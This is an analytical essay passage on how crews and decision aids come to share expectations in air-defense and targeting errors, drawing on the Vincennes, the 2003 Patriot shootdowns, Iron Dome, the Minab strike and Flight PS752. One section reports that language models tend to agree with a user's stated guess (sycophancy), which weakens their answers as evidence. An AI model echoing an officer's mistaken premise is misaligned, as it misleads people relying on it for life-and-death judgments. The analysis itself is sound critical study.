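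The low number of reversals is probably the most useful result for air defense, because it suggests that scenario fulfillment is much rarer than ordinary underweighting. But the participants read paragraphs by email, had up to two hours to finish, and were not under attack. A watchstander glancing at changing numbers has more opportunity to misread them and less chance to go back and check.

### Does the order of the evidence matter?

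Bayes' rule multiplies likelihood ratios, so the order of the evidence does not affect the result. Officers who receive the same facts in a different order should therefore reach the same identification. Researchers can test for bias by varying the order, even if they do not know which identification is right. The test fails only if the order carries information, as when an aircraft turns away after a warning instead of before it.

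Adelman and Bresnick (1995), in *Examining the Effect of Information Sequence*, tested Patriot officers on the Army's simulators at Fort Bliss, Texas. Under certain conditions, the officers identified aircraft differently and took different engagement actions when they received the same information in a different order.

Adelman reports in *Demonstrating the Effect of Context on the Information Processing* that the officers gave more weight sometimes to the first information and sometimes to the last, depending on whether they could explain the latest information away. For example, a crew may have provisionally identified an aircraft as friendly. If the aircraft then leaves its assigned corridor, the crew can blame the weather and keep its first judgment. If the aircraft starts jamming the crew's radar, an innocent explanation is much harder to find, and the new information outweighs the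 old.

This makes the effect less mechanical than simply sticking with a first impression, and it makes ambiguous cues the dangerous ones. Hutchins and colleagues give the example of a low-flying aircraft that slows down. Its pilot might be trying to get better targeting information or might have another reason. They also consider altitude hard to interpret between 10,000 and 20,000 feet, where many aircraft fly. An officer who already has an identification in mind can fit such cues to it without feeling that he is ignoring evidence.

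Adelman found the effect in two-person teams as well as in individuals, and the Army analysts who grew more confident had also worked in pairs. A second person who receives the same information in the same order does not necessarily correct the first. However, the Patriot experiments used small amounts of evidence. Cheikes and colleagues note that one of them depended on only five critical items, whereas a real engagement produces a continuous stream of information.

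An expectation also affects how much evidence people collect. In the threat-assessment model that Liebhaber and Feher built from their studies of Navy personnel, an officer checks the six most important cues first and looks at the others only if one of the six is surprising. This rule is efficient when time is short, but an officer who misreads a surprising value as the expected one will also skip the cues that might have exposed the mistake.

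### How can one report sound like several?

A captain should be more confident that an aircraft is hostile after hearing it from three people than from one, provided each of them looked for himself. Suppose each report has a likelihood ratio of 3. Starting from even odds, three independent reports give odds of 3 × 3 × 3, or 27:1, which is a probability of 96 percent. If one person read a display and the other two repeated what they heard, the captain has only one piece of evidence and should put the probability at 75 percent. Starting from odds of 1:99, the probability is 21 percent with three independent reports and 3 percent with one.

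Reports are independent if, once we know what the aircraft really is, learning what one person reported tells us nothing more about what another will report. Three operators reading three displays might come close to this, although a fault in the shared radar picture would mislead all of them. If they share a voice circuit, their reports are much less independent, because each may hear an identification before looking at his own display and then read the display with that identification in mind.

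This can happen without anyone being careless. Crew members are expected to pass on alarming reports and to keep them brief when the circuit is busy. But a brief report usually leaves out where the information came from. By the time it reaches the captain, "he says it's descending" and "I see it descending" may both have been shortened to "descending." That is one way several people on the Vincennes could have supported the claim that the aircraft was descending when it wasn't.

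A team can also make a mistaken report harder to withdraw. Once other people have acted on the report, by relabeling the track or changing the wording of a warning, their actions look like confirmation to the operator who made it, even if he was only fairly sure at first.

### Is fitting data to a story how experts succeed?

The psychologist Gary Klein and others who study experienced people at work would object to calling this kind of reasoning a defect. As Hutchins and colleagues summarize the research, experts under time pressure recognize a situation as a familiar type, recall a response that worked before, and check whether it is feasible now. They rarely list and compare their options. If the facts are incomplete or seem contradictory, they build a story that accounts for them. In a chapter of *Decision Making in Action* (Klein, 1993), a collection of research on this approach, Nancy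 Pennington and Reid Hastie propose that people construct a plausible explanation from the available information and base their decision on it.

On this view, an officer who explains away an odd reading is usually right. Hutchins and colleagues estimate that a decision maker with access to all the data would use about twelve variables to assess a contact. If each variable were misleading one time in ten, independently of the others, 72 percent of contacts would show at least one misleading cue. A crew that dropped its working identification whenever a cue didn't fit would have trouble identifying most contacts.

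I find this persuasive as a defense of explaining conflicting data, but it does not cover misreporting them. An officer who says "it's climbing, but a fighter might climb before it attacks" has interpreted the climb to fit his expectation but still reported it accurately. The captain can reject that interpretation and still know that the aircraft is climbing. If the officer reports a descent instead, the captain no longer has that information to work with.

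The defense also depends on the first recognition usually being right. People acquire that skill where cues reliably predict outcomes and where they soon find out whether they were wrong. A firefighter, for example, sees whether the fire goes out. US crews in the Gulf challenged many Iranian military aircraft but very few airliners, so they had little chance to learn what an airliner looks like when a crew has mistaken it for a fighter.

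According to Roberts, Captain Rogers defended his crew by pointing to their skill at such encounters in training. But if most inbound aircraft in exercises turn out to be attackers, training will make a crew good at recognizing attacks and also too quick to expect them when operating under a commercial airway.

### What does hindsight do to the diagnosis?

Hindsight bias is the tendency to overestimate how predictable an event was once we know the outcome. Anyone who studies Flight 655 today knows that it was an airliner, so the climb and the civilian transponder code stand out, while the unanswered warnings seem easy to excuse. Knowing the answer changes how much weight each cue seems to deserve, as an extremely strong prior would. Critics attribute a similar mistake to the crew. One partial remedy is to ask how the same evidence would look if the aircraft had been an F-14 and the captain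 had held his fire.

The appeal of a coherent story can distort official accounts too. According to Roberts, the earliest reports wrongly stated that the airliner was outside its corridor and descending, and that the Vincennes was rushing to defend a merchant ship.

On October 6, 1988, five psychologists testified to Congress about the shootdown on behalf of the American Psychological Association. They blamed "predictable failings" of human judgment under intense stress, compounded by complex technology. Roberts found this surprising, because the Navy medical team that had spent three days with the captain and crew found no overt psychological illness and recommended no changes to the crew or its procedures. Both conclusions can be true, since mentally healthy people also misread displays. But the psychologists already knew what had happened when they called the failings predictable.

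A real prediction would have to specify which errors stressed crews make and how often. Hutchins and colleagues describe some later evidence from the Navy's research program on decision-making under stress. In a baseline experiment, six pairs of experienced officers, playing a captain and a tactical action officer, worked through four demanding scenarios in a simulated combat information center. On average, they took only half of the actions the rules of engagement required. Most of their serious errors were failures to act, such as not defending the ship against an aircraft within weapons range. The researchers counted only two wrongful engagements, both because the officers had skipped steps such as identifying or warning the aircraft first.

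Some officers did misperceive data. Some, for example, reported that a contact was turning away when it was still inbound, which makes a threat look smaller. The researchers mostly blamed overloaded attention and memory for these errors. No one would therefore have predicted a false report of an attack from stress and complexity alone. The expectation of an F-14 has to explain why the error went in that direction.

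The choice of cases adds to the problem. The National Research Council's *Measuring Human Capabilities* (2015) concludes that cognitive biases appear broadly relevant to the military, based partly on analyses of large-scale disasters. Cheikes and colleagues mention similar anecdotal evidence about intelligence failures, but add in a footnote that relying on it may itself be confirmation bias. They have a point, because researchers who want to learn how often an expectation misleads a crew would also need to count the tense encounters in which the expectation was right, or in which the crew expected an attack but changed its mind in time, and these rarely lead to an inquiry.

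## How can a decision aid come to share its crew's expectation?

A decision aid can be biased toward "hostile" before the evidence is conclusive, even though it has no expectations of its own. The bias comes from the people who chose its threshold, collected its training data, typed the labels it reads or worded the question it was asked, often after reading the same warnings as the crew. This can happen in at least six ways. Public accounts show that some of them have occurred in real operations. For the others, the mechanism is clear, but there is little or no evidence that it has affected a fielded system.

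### Thresholds tuned to the expected threat

Late on March 25, 2018, Israel's Iron Dome rocket-defense system launched interceptors at machine-gun fire. The Palestinian group Hamas was holding a live-fire exercise in Gaza, and the system misclassified some of the gunfire as rockets heading for the Israeli community of Zikim, although nobody had fired a rocket. Ahronheim (2018), in *IDF says Iron Dome launch in response to gunfire not a malfunction*, reports 10 interceptors, while Gross, in *$1 million worth of Iron Dome missiles fired at nothing*, reports about 20, at roughly $50,000 each.

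Brigadier General Zvika Haimovich, who headed Israel's air defenses, denied that there had been any human or technical error. The military had raised the system's sensitivity because of demonstrations planned in Gaza for the coming weeks. The crew had five seconds to decide, and Haimovich defended the battery commander's choice to intercept. The Jewish Press quotes him as telling reporters that the system was over-sensitive "in concert with the situation analysis" that the military carries out from time to time, so adjusting the machine to the threat assessment was normal practice. The crew presumably knew about the same assessment, but neither newspaper describes what the commander was thinking.

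Lowering a threshold can be the right policy when an attack is likely, but it makes each alert weaker evidence. In the earlier example, the threat score averages 0 for harmless aircraft and 2 for hostile ones. An aid that raises an alert above a score of 1 catches 84 percent of hostile contacts and wrongly flags 16 percent of harmless ones, so an alert multiplies the odds of an attack by 5.3. With the threshold at 0, the aid catches 98 percent of hostile contacts but flags half of the harmless ones, so an alert only doubles the odds. A crew that starts from even odds should then put the chance of an attack at 66 percent, but will put it at 84 percent if nobody has told them about the new setting.

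The absence of an alert, however, becomes more informative at the lower threshold, where it is 22 times as probable with a harmless aircraft as with a hostile one, up from 5.3 times. A tense crew may get more use from a sensitive aid by noticing which aircraft it does not flag.

A crew that expects an attack will probably demand less evidence too, so the same assessment loosens both the machine's check and the crew's. In the Israeli case, the error may also have spread beyond the battery. Gross reports that Israeli tanks shelled two Hamas positions afterward, and that the army may have believed the exercise fire was aimed at Israel.

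Rules written to identify one threat can also match other objects, as when a Patriot battery classified a British jet as a missile in 2003.

### Training data with too many attackers

A learned classifier picks up a prior from its training data, even if nobody intends it to. If half of its training examples were fighters, it in effect starts from even odds that a new contact is a fighter. Engineers may have good reason to choose that mix, because real attackers are rare and a model trained on very few of them will recognize them badly. Exercises are a convenient source of examples, but they can contain far more attacks than ordinary patrols.

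Statisticians call the mismatch prior shift. The correction multiplies the classifier's probability for each class by the ratio of the new prior to the training prior, then divides each result by the sum of the results so that the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose a classifier trained on equal numbers of fighters and airliners gives a contact a 90 percent chance of being a fighter. Where the ship is operating, only one contact in a hundred is a fighter.

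- Fighter: 0.90 × (0.01 ÷ 0.50) = 0.018
- Airliner: 0.10 × (0.99 ÷ 0.50) = 0.198

The total is 0.216, so the corrected probability of a fighter is 0.018 ÷ 0.216, or about 8 percent. The radar data are the same in both cases. An operator who sees "90 percent" cannot tell that most of that confidence came from the training mix.

The correction assumes that only the mix of aircraft has changed, and that fighters and airliners each still look the way they did in training. An enemy who starts flying along commercial routes breaks that assumption. The correction also requires the classifier's outputs to be accurate probabilities, and many models are overconfident. It can't add a class that was missing from training. A model trained only on fighters and missiles can only classify an airliner as one or the other, and there is no training prior for airliners to divide by.

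Someone also has to supply the new prior. If intelligence officers take it from a warning the crew has already read, the corrected output will share the crew's expectation by design. Removing the prior may be safer. In this example, odds of 9:1 from a classifier trained at 1:1 give a likelihood ratio of 9, which the crew can combine with its own prior, so that the prior counts only once.

Militaries rarely publish the make-up of their training sets, so it is hard to say whether any fielded air-defense classifier has this problem. On March 1, 2026, the day after the United States and Israel went to war with Iran, Kuwaiti forces shot down three American F-15s. Four days later, neither government had explained the shootdowns, and news reports differed on whether a Patriot battery or a Kuwaiti fighter had fired. New Lines Magazine's *A 'Friendly Fire' Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of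 AI* (2026) treats the incident as a warning about AI. Software biased toward identifying aircraft as Iranian missiles is one possible cause, but the article offers no evidence for it.

### Labels that come back as data

When an operator on the Vincennes typed "F-14" beside the airliner's track, the label appeared on the same screen as the radar data. An AI aid can also use such a label as an input. Its recommendation then looks like an independent finding, although it depends on something a person typed in, perhaps years earlier.

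The closest recent example is from ground targeting. On February 28, 2026, US cruise missiles hit an elementary school in the Iranian city of Minab. A United Nations fact-finding mission counted 157 dead, 123 of them children, and other counts are higher. The site had once been part of a military base. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) summarizes a Bloomberg investigation whose sources were involved in the military's internal review. They said military records still labeled the school a facility of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. The Maven Smart System, targeting software made by Palantir, then included it among the sites it recommended for attack. According to the same sources, some staff at US Central Command trusted those recommendations too much.

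People had at least two chances to catch the old label. An analyst flagged changes at the site in 2019, but the note was lost between systems that did not exchange data, according to a Los Angeles Times investigation described in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. Cohen reports in CNN's *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* that senior commanders also bypassed database warnings that intelligence about potential targets was severely out of date. Two of Cohen's sources said the commanders did this for "expediency."

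Maven's recommendation apparently rested on the target records, so a reviewer who checked it against those records would have found that they agreed. According to Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, reviewers with outdated information likewise had little reason to doubt the target unless they compared new satellite photos with old ones.

Officials told The New York Times (2026) in March that new technology was an unlikely cause of the strike and that human error was probably to blame. Just Security cites reports of a preliminary inquiry that blamed outdated target coding by the Defense Intelligence Agency. Bloomberg's account is compatible with this, since software can pass on a person's mistake. It is unclear whether a slower process with more people would have noticed the school. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that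 the Pentagon had still not released its findings in late November.

Unlike the Vincennes case, Minab involved a stationary target, a building, and planners were not limited to the few minutes a missile crew has. The error could also get through without anyone distorting what they saw, so Minab is an example of a shared expectation without scenario fulfillment.

### One report counted twice

A fusion system combines reports from several sources into one estimate. It can count one report twice, for instance when the report arrives directly and again inside another ship's assessment. The crew can make the same mistake if they hear a report and then treat the system's output, which already includes it, as separate confirmation.

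Suppose one contact in a hundred is hostile, and a ship receives an intelligence warning with a likelihood ratio of 11. The aid factors in the warning and displays a 10 percent chance of an attack. The crew has also read the warning. They assume the 10 percent comes from the sensors alone, so they raise it further to account for the warning.

| Use of the warning | Odds of an attack | Probability |
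|---|---|---|
| Not yet used | 1:99 | 1% |
| The aid applies it | 1:9 | 10% |
| The crew applies it again | 11:9 | 55% |
| It arrives once more in another ship's assessment | 121:9 | 93% |

The right answer is 10 percent in every row after the first.

To combine two estimates properly, a crew has to divide out whatever they have in common:

combined odds = crew's odds × aid's odds ÷ odds from the shared information

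Here all three are 1:9, so the combined odds are also 1:9. If the aid has also detected a radar cue with a likelihood ratio of 3, its odds and the combined odds are both 1:3, a 25 percent chance of an attack. A crew that counted the warning again would get 79 percent. The formula is easy to use if the crew knows what the aid has already taken into account, but a percentage alone doesn't show that.

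Double counting makes measurements look too precise as well. If two independent altitude readings each have a standard error of 200 feet, their average has a standard error of 141 feet. If the second reading is a copy of the first, the error is still 200 feet, but a system that assumes independence will report 141. In a network of ships and radars, a station can also receive its own earlier estimate back from a neighbor and treat it as independent confirmation, which engineers call data incest. One remedy is covariance intersection, which combines estimates when their overlap is unknown. It still reports an error of 200 feet for two copies of the same reading, but it loses some precision when the readings are independent.

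The Pentagon is seeking software that would mix these kinds of input. In September, the Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology for the military, requested a system that fuses radar and other sensor feeds with classified intelligence reports and produces "confidence-scored alerts," preferably within two seconds (Peck, 2026, *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats*). An analyst who had read one of those intelligence reports could easily count it twice, once from reading it and again through the system's alert. This is an inference from the list of inputs, and Peck does not discuss the problem.

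### A question that contains the answer

An officer might ask a language model, "How long until the F-14 can attack us?" The officer has already called the aircraft an F-14. A model generates its answer from the text it receives, so a direct answer would give the range of an F-14's weapons and might leave out any doubt that the aircraft is an F-14.

An open question can have the same effect if the officer states an opinion first. In experiments, language models have tended to agree with views their users expressed, a behavior known as sycophancy.

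Even a mild tendency of this kind can make the model's agreement nearly useless as evidence. Suppose that, without a hint from the user, a model answers "fighter" for 80 percent of fighters and 20 percent of airliners. That answer has a likelihood ratio of 4, so it should raise a crew's estimate that the aircraft is a fighter from 50 to 80 percent. If an officer's hint raises the model's figures to 95 and 70 percent, the model recognizes more fighters, but the likelihood ratio drops to about 1.4 and the crew's estimate should rise from 50 to only 58 percent.

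Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, reports that Anthropic's language model Claude became part of the military targeting system Maven in late 2024, and that commanders could use the combined system to list targets by type, such as missile batteries or radar stations. A request for missile batteries could return a site that somebody had wrongly labeled as one, without anyone having checked what the site is now.

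Accounts of Claude's role differ. The Decoder reports that it suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day of the war, while The New York Times reports that it does not directly create targets but helps identify points of interest for intelligence officers. Neither describes the model repeating an officer's mistaken guess, so the evidence that models can do this comes from laboratories.

### Past decisions used as training labels

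To train a classifier, engineers need to know what past contacts really were, and often nobody finds out. The aircraft turns away or flies on, and the archive records what the crew decided at the time. A model fitted to those decisions learns to predict what crews will call an aircraft.

The 1988 guidance was to mark every track from Iran "unknown assumed enemy." If an archive held 1,000 tracks labeled this way, 950 of them harmless, a classifier trained on it would learn to treat every aircraft from Iran as an enemy. Tested on other tracks from the same archive, it would match every label but misidentify about 95 percent of the aircraft. Nobody is known to have built such a classifier, but engineers can make a milder version of the mistake whenever they measure an aid by its agreement with experts, because the aid gets credit for reproducing the experts' shared errors.

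The problem can grow once the aid is in service, because its output influences the decisions that become the next set of labels. Crews also look less closely at contacts it ranks low, so they are less likely to notice when a low ranking is wrong.

Maven already has part of such a loop. According to Klare, it can review damage reports after an attack and automatically produce new target lists within minutes. This differs from retraining a model on past decisions, which Klare does not report anyone doing. But if a damage report repeats a mistaken description of a target, the next list may contain the same mistake.

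Someone has to go back and establish what the target was. Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that in his experience civilian casualties "often came from false assumptions that go unchallenged," and that AI can speed up such errors if it copies current practice. Lewis worried less about whether a human or a machine decides than about whether anyone checks the answer afterward.

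Checking has been slow in the Minab case. Cohen's sources said that by early July the Pentagon had not ordered the usual third stage of review, in which analysts re-examine all the relevant imagery and intelligence. They also said that Central Command had let only a handful of officers see what investigators learned from interviews, although this information might have helped commanders who were still ordering strikes. A US official replied that the independent investigation was meant to replace the third stage.

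### AI aids in use in late 2026

The best-documented military AI aids help people choose targets on the ground rather than identify aircraft. Maven began in 2017 as a project to sort drone footage. It now combines radar signals, imagery and intercepted communications, and can suggest which unit should attack a target and with what weapons. Klare cites a White House count of more than 13,000 targets struck in the first 38 days of the Iran war. The US military has since barred Anthropic from providing its services and brought in OpenAI and other companies.

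Maven also reduces the number of people involved. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports that before the war, twenty people in the Army's 18th Airborne Corps used it to match a targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq that had needed more than two thousand. The paper also lists Gospel and Lavender, which Israel has used in Gaza, and Ukraine's Delta, GisArta and Kropyva, which combine battlefield data and make recommendations. A smaller staff is cheaper and faster, but it leaves fewer people to notice that a record is wrong.

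Very little is public about these systems' priors or thresholds. Israeli officials confirmed that they had made Iron Dome more sensitive, but the press reports give no figures. Kahn and colleagues write in a footnote that Israel's use of Lavender reflected the confidence levels its commanders accepted, but they do not give the levels. Their wording suggests that commanders set the threshold. Descriptions of Maven cover its inputs and outputs, but not how it weighs an old record against a new image.

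After Minab, Central Command expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). How much this helps will depend on the data the AI checks against. Fresh satellite images could show that a label is outdated, but a second model using the same database would probably confirm the label.

The most ambitious American air defense plan is Golden Dome, a missile shield for the United States. Defense One's *New Golden Dome details emerge from industry day* (2025) describes Pentagon slides that mention an "AI-Enabled Fire Control Concept," but officials did not explain what it would mean in practice. The article adds that some parts of missile defense, such as target warning, already use AI. DefenseScoop's *Initial Golden Dome tests focused on C2, software* (2026) reports that the first large tests concentrated on command-and-control software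 and the links between sensors and weapons.

The program's manager, General Michael Guetlein, described the human role more clearly in September 2026. *Sensor-to-shooter is a decision, not a wire* (Gopalaswamy and Dant, 2026) quotes him as saying that the system can be "100% human-in-the-loop" in peacetime and move toward more automation as the threat accelerates. This makes sense because people cannot individually approve shots at hundreds of missiles. But human checking would shrink when the crew most expects an attack, and operators might also make the software more sensitive then, as the Israeli military did with Iron Dome.

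## What do other shootdown inquiries say about crews and machines that agreed?

The crew of the Vincennes misreported an aircraft that their system was measuring correctly. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the mistake began with the computer of a US Patriot battery, which classified a British jet as a missile. The soldiers at the consoles were watching for missiles and had been trained to trust the computer, and they fired. This is probably the clearest case on public record of a machine and a crew prepared for the same threat.

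In the later cases, much of the evidence that might have revealed the mistake was missing because equipment was faulty or badly set up. This makes it harder to tell how much the crew's expectation contributed.

| Case | What the machine showed | What the crew expected | What else failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| British Tornado, Kuwait, March 2003 | A missile flying at the battery | Iraqi missiles | The jet's transponder and the battery's communications |
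| US F/A-18, Iraq, April 2003 | A ballistic missile | Iraqi ballistic missiles | Probably radar interference, and perhaps a misunderstood order |
| Flight PS752, Tehran, January 2020 | An aircraft on a false bearing | US cruise missiles | Launcher alignment, communications and airspace control |
| US F/A-18, Red Sea, December 2024 | Aircraft tagged "unknown" | Houthi missiles, and no friendly jets still in the air | Transponder queries, the data link and joint training |

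### How a Patriot battery took a Tornado for a missile

Shortly before 3 a.m. on March 23, 2003, a Patriot missile hit a Royal Air Force Tornado at about 18,000 feet as it descended toward its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq, killing both crew members. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarizes the findings of the British board of inquiry, which had the jet's data recorder, the wreckage and statements from British and American witnesses.

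The battery's main job was to protect ground troops from Iraqi ballistic missiles. It could also fire in self-defense at anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radar signals. The Patriot computer identified these by their flight profile and other characteristics, including the absence of an IFF reply. Its criteria were very broad because they covered the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide. The Tornado met these criteria when it began its descent. The board thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq.

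The crew saw a symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming directly at them. They sent an IFF query, got no answer, and launched. They had only about a minute to decide, though Israel's Iron Dome crew had just five seconds in 2018.

That query mostly repeated a check the computer had already made. The computer had applied the missile label partly because it got no reply, so another missing reply from the same transponder added little independent evidence. The board doesn't make this point, but it follows from the board's description of the system.

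The first silence is stronger evidence of a missile if friendly aircraft rarely fail to answer. A missile never answers, so if one friendly aircraft in a hundred also fails to, silence has a likelihood ratio of 100 in favor of a missile. If one in five fails to, the ratio is only 5, and a crew that counts the silence twice will act as if it were 25. Nobody has published the true rate for 2003, but the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel of outside experts that advises the US Secretary of Defense, found that Mode IV, the encrypted military IFF mode, performed "very poorly" in the war. It had done so in many training exercises too, and the panel was puzzled that nobody had fixed it.

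The Tornado's transponder was almost certainly broken. Ground crew had tested it before engine start, and the navigator checked the switches at the right times, but the board found no firm evidence that it answered any queries during the mission. The most likely cause was a power failure that triggered no cockpit warning. Crews had a procedure for returning to base without IFF, but they could use it only if they knew their IFF had failed.

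The battery was also largely isolated. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so it reached battalion headquarters by radio through a neighboring battery. It had not loaded the codes for Mode I, an unencrypted mode that all coalition aircraft used in Iraq. The board counted the missing codes as a contributory factor, although loading them would have made no difference if the power failure had disabled every mode. The isolation probably mattered more. The board thought a fuller picture of the airspace would have made the crew more likely to recognize a friendly aircraft with a dead transponder.

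A crew and a machine can lock in each other's mistakes. The inquiry found that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But Patriot crews learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and their training had concentrated on generic threats rather than on Iraq's weapons or on spotting false alarms. The computer's criteria were generic too. Both the training and the criteria covered a broad class of missiles, and neither dealt much with returning friendly jets.

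The screen showed a missile, and the crew believed it. Nothing in the British summary suggests that anyone distorted what was on the screen, so this was a shared expectation without scenario fulfillment. Automation bias describes the crew's part well enough.

US Central Command attributed the misidentification to the jet's failed transponder and found no negligence by the Patriot crew, according to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British board agreed that the crew had followed the rules of engagement, but it judged those rules too weak to protect a friendly aircraft. Five of the eight contributory factors it identified concerned the Patriot and how the Army used it.

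### Two mistakes in 41,000 flights

A classifier that is very rarely wrong overall can still be wrong in a large share of the cases where it recommends firing, if friendly aircraft far outnumber enemy missiles. The Defense Science Board reported that in about 30 days of war, Patriot batteries engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. That is more than 4,000 friendly flights for every missile engaged.

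Patriots shot down two friendly aircraft in that time, or 18 percent of the 11 targets that US Patriots engaged. The error rate looks low, at about 1 in 20,000, if each sortie counts as one opportunity for the mistake.

The error rate per observation was lower still, because up to 62 batteries could detect the same aircraft repeatedly. The panel put the number of possible observations in the millions. But wrong labels may have been much more common than wrong launches. *Machine Failing* (2024), an academic study of software in military accidents, reports that pilots feared flying near Patriots because the radars locked on to them so often.

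That study counts three friendly-fire incidents in 12 engagements instead of two in 11. In the third incident, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16. The pilot mistook the battery for an enemy missile site and destroyed the radar, but nobody was hurt.

The 4,000-to-1 ratio was the most important fact for a crew expecting missiles to know, but neither their training nor their displays seem to have made it clear. The Defense Science Board concluded that the Patriot's largely automatic operation suited a heavy missile attack but was poorly suited to a sky full of friendly aircraft. It also called the Patriot's missile defense a substantial success. Eight of the nine engagements clearly succeeded, the ninth probably did, and none of those missiles caused deaths or damage. A crew that hesitated each time the system labeled a target a missile might have spared both aircraft, but it might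 also have let a missile through, and planners had worried about chemical warheads.

### The F/A-18 and the reports that confirmed each other

On April 2, 2003, ten days after the loss of the Tornado, Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy F/A-18 near Karbala in central Iraq, killing its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. His jet was one of two heading back to their carrier. Central Command took more than 20 months to release a summary of its findings, and it did not release the full report.

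According to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), one Patriot battery identified the jet as an Iraqi missile and notified a command center, which designated its flight path as a missile track. Seconds later, a second battery nearer the front also detected the jet, took it for a missile, and decided that it was the target. The summary describes operators becoming "increasingly confident that they were all detecting the same hostile missile" before the command center ordered a launch. It does not explain why anyone mistook a plane for a much faster missile.

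John Hawley, an Army psychologist who had worked on the Patriot since the late 1970s, led the Army Research Laboratory's study of its crews after the war. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), he writes that the system reported a ballistic missile where there was none, and that investigators later attributed the false track to electromagnetic interference. *Machine Failing* explains that when Patriot radars operated close together and followed the same aircraft, their pulses could produce false missile trajectories, known as ghost tracks.

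If that is what happened, the second battery's report added very little evidence, because the condition that created the false track, several radars following one aircraft, would also tend to create several reports of it. The operators were right that they were all detecting the same thing, and on the information they had, it was reasonable to treat the reports as separate confirmation.

Hawley also gives a different account of the launch. After the Tornado shootdown, some units had put their launchers on standby so that the system could stay in automatic mode but not fire until people had taken a second look. When the false missile appeared, the battalion's tactical director ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He wanted to prepare to fire, but the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired as soon as it was ready. The director either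 did not know this would happen or forgot in the moment. The interceptor was a PAC-3, which uses its own seeker to steer into its target at the end of its flight. While searching for the nonexistent missile, the seeker found the F/A-18.

The two accounts may describe the same order, which the director meant as a command to get ready and the summary recorded as a command to launch. The accounts also differ on discipline. Hawley says an Army board recommended reprimanding the director for not aborting the interceptor in flight, a recommendation Hawley considered hindsight bias. A Central Command spokeswoman told The Washington Post that no disciplinary action was warranted, so someone may have overruled the board.

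Whichever account is right, the standby arrangement gave people more time to check the track but no new evidence. Commanders had introduced the pause after the Tornado shootdown so that a person would look again before the system fired. The people who looked again saw the same false track, along with reports from others who were looking at it too.

### Why did the crews trust the computer?

According to Hawley, the Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, an American system of the early 1970s for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Almost nothing friendly flies there, and in a nuclear war a mistaken launch would be a minor concern. The Patriot works much lower down, among airliners and friendly jets. Early studies found its algorithms too "brittle" for conventional air threats, meaning they handled unusual or ambiguous situations unreliably. When the Army first fielded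 the system in the 1980s, it advised crews not to use automatic mode.

That changed in the 1991 Gulf War, when crews switched to automatic because people couldn't engage ballistic missiles fast enough. There were anecdotal reports of near misses with friendly aircraft but no shootdowns, and Hawley thinks the Army became complacent. In 1992 he warned about the risks in an unpublished paper, without success. The Army then reduced its crews' experience and training. Kahn and colleagues report that by 2002 the Army's official guidance made automatic engagement the default.

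Hawley, a psychologist, had warned about overtrust in a paper 11 years earlier, which is stronger evidence than a claim of prediction made in hindsight. He recalls a senior technical investigator telling him that the paper had predicted everything that happened to the Patriot in Iraq, though this is his own recollection. The warning was also too general to predict which aircraft a crew would shoot at or why.

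In *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011), Hawley blames two problems. The first is "undisciplined automation" by designers, who automated everything they could and left people to monitor the rest, which people do badly. The second is "automation misuse," the crews' excessive reliance on that automation. Hawley's team was careful not to blame the crews too much, since they had done what the Army trained them to do. The Army's board criticized training that emphasized rote drills over critical thinking and faulted developers and users alike for their "fascination with and blind faith in technology."

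*Machine Failing* traces the cause further back, to how the military buys software. Contractors usually settle the requirements, build the system and test it with soldiers only at the end, when changing the design is slow and expensive. Operational tests had already shown that a Patriot might mistake an aircraft for an anti-radiation missile, but nobody corrected the problem or included it in crew training.

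The study also recalls an earlier Patriot failure of the opposite kind, in 1991, when a battery failed to intercept an Iraqi Scud that killed 28 American soldiers in a barracks at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia. The battery's software lost precision when it ran for a long time without a restart. Specialists knew about the fault and had written a fix, but gave it low priority because they did not expect crews to leave the computer running that long.

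This explanation is more compatible with Hawley's than it first appears. Poor procurement explains how broad missile criteria got into the computer and stayed there, while poor training explains why the crew did not question the label those criteria produced. Together they describe where the expectation shared by the crew and the computer came from, and someone could have interrupted it at either point.

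The sources disagree about the remedy. The Defense Science Board wanted operators to have more control over a Patriot battery. *Machine Failing* argues that even experienced operators probably could not have reduced the risk much, because they had so little time and information for overruling the system. The British findings partly support both views. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had a minute to decide, and waiting would probably have helped, but most of all they lacked a source of information other than the computer.

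After the second shootdown, the Air Force, which controls Patriot units in the field, barred them from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defense. Hawley notes that this in effect took the Patriot out of the war, since ballistic missiles usually arrive too quickly for crews to ask permission. Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles at defended areas, so it never became clear what harm the rule could do.

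The Army later added a feature called Weapon Safe, which requires an operator to consent explicitly to each engagement. It also began teaching trainees to question the system and look for evidence against its classifications. Hawley thought the most important change was the acceptance that the system can be wrong. But training had not become much longer, and by 2017 incidents like those of 2003 were still occurring in operational tests, especially when events did not follow the script.

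### Flight PS752 and the misaligned launcher

On January 8, 2020, Iran fired ballistic missiles at bases in Iraq that housed American troops, then prepared for retaliation. A few hours later, an Iranian air-defense unit near Tehran shot down Ukraine International Airlines Flight PS752, which had just taken off for Kyiv, and killed all 176 people on board. Commanders had warned air-defense units to expect cruise missiles.

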